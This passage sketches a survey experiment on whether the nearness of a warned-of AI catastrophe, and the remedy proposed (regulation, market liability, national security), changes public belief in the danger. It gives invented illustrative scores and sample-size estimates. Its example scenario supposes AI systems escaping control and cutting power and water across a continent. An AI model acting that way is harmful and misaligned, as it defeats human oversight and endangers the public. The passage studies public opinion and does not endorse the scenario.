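The missing experiment would vary nearness and the remedy separately. Everyone who gets a warning would read about the same catastrophe, for example AI systems that escape control and cut off power and water across a continent. Half would read that experts expect it within three years, and half within thirty. The warning would then propose one of the following remedies, or none:

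- **Regulation:** a federal agency licenses the most powerful models.
- **Market:** companies pay for any harm their AI does, so insurers insist on safety tests before they will cover it.
- **National security:** the armed forces guard the most powerful models, and the government keeps advanced chips from hostile countries.

The market remedy has some appeal on the right. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports strong support for making AI companies liable for harm. A final group would see no message, so the experiment could detect whether the messages backfire.

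The experiment would measure belief in the danger on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose people who dislike regulation average 33 when they see no message. The invented scores below would be strong evidence that the nearness of a danger makes an unwelcome remedy more threatening.

| Remedy in the warning | Danger within thirty years | Danger within three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 42 |
| Regulation | 35 | 30 |
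| Market | 38 | 42 |
| National security | 38 | 42 |

Adding regulation lowers belief by 3 points when the danger is distant and by 12 when it is near. Only the near warning with regulation backfires, leaving belief at 30, compared with 33 among people who read nothing. If early dates fail because readers find them implausible, belief should be low after the near warning whatever the remedy. If nearness instead makes people try harder to be accurate, regulation should lower belief less when the danger is near.

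The belief question should ask how likely the catastrophe is if governments and companies do nothing new. Otherwise, a reader who thinks licensing would work could reasonably lower her estimate of the danger after reading about it, even if she has no aversion to it. The question should also cover the same period for everyone, such as the next fifty years, so that the two dates don't change what people are estimating. Half the participants could rate the remedy before answering, to check whether some of the doubt about the danger is only a way of objecting to the remedy.

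Researchers should measure how much people dislike each remedy in a separate survey some weeks earlier. Party affiliation is a poor substitute because the parties' positions on AI have changed so often. Researchers should also ask different people how strict and effective each remedy seems, because a weak market policy might lower belief in the danger by making the problem sound minor. The national-security version might instead raise belief, because a mention of hostile countries could frighten people by itself. It may also prompt new objections. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which describes an early survey experiment on the subject, concluded that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the policy trade-offs.

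The full design would be expensive because it needs so many participants. The main question is whether nearness strengthens the effect of regulation more among people who dislike regulation than among people who don't. Answering it requires comparing eight averages, with a standard error of 8/√N, twice that of an ordinary interaction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 12,500 people for that comparison alone, and about 28,000 for all nine groups.

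A cheaper first step would be to give about 3,100 people only the near warning, paired with either regulation or the market remedy. That is enough people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in how those who dislike regulation and everyone else react to the change of remedy. A second version could replace regulation with a slowdown and compare technology enthusiasts with everyone else. If the remedy made no difference to belief in either version, an effect large enough to worry campaigners would be unlikely, and there would be little reason to pay for the other 25,000 people.
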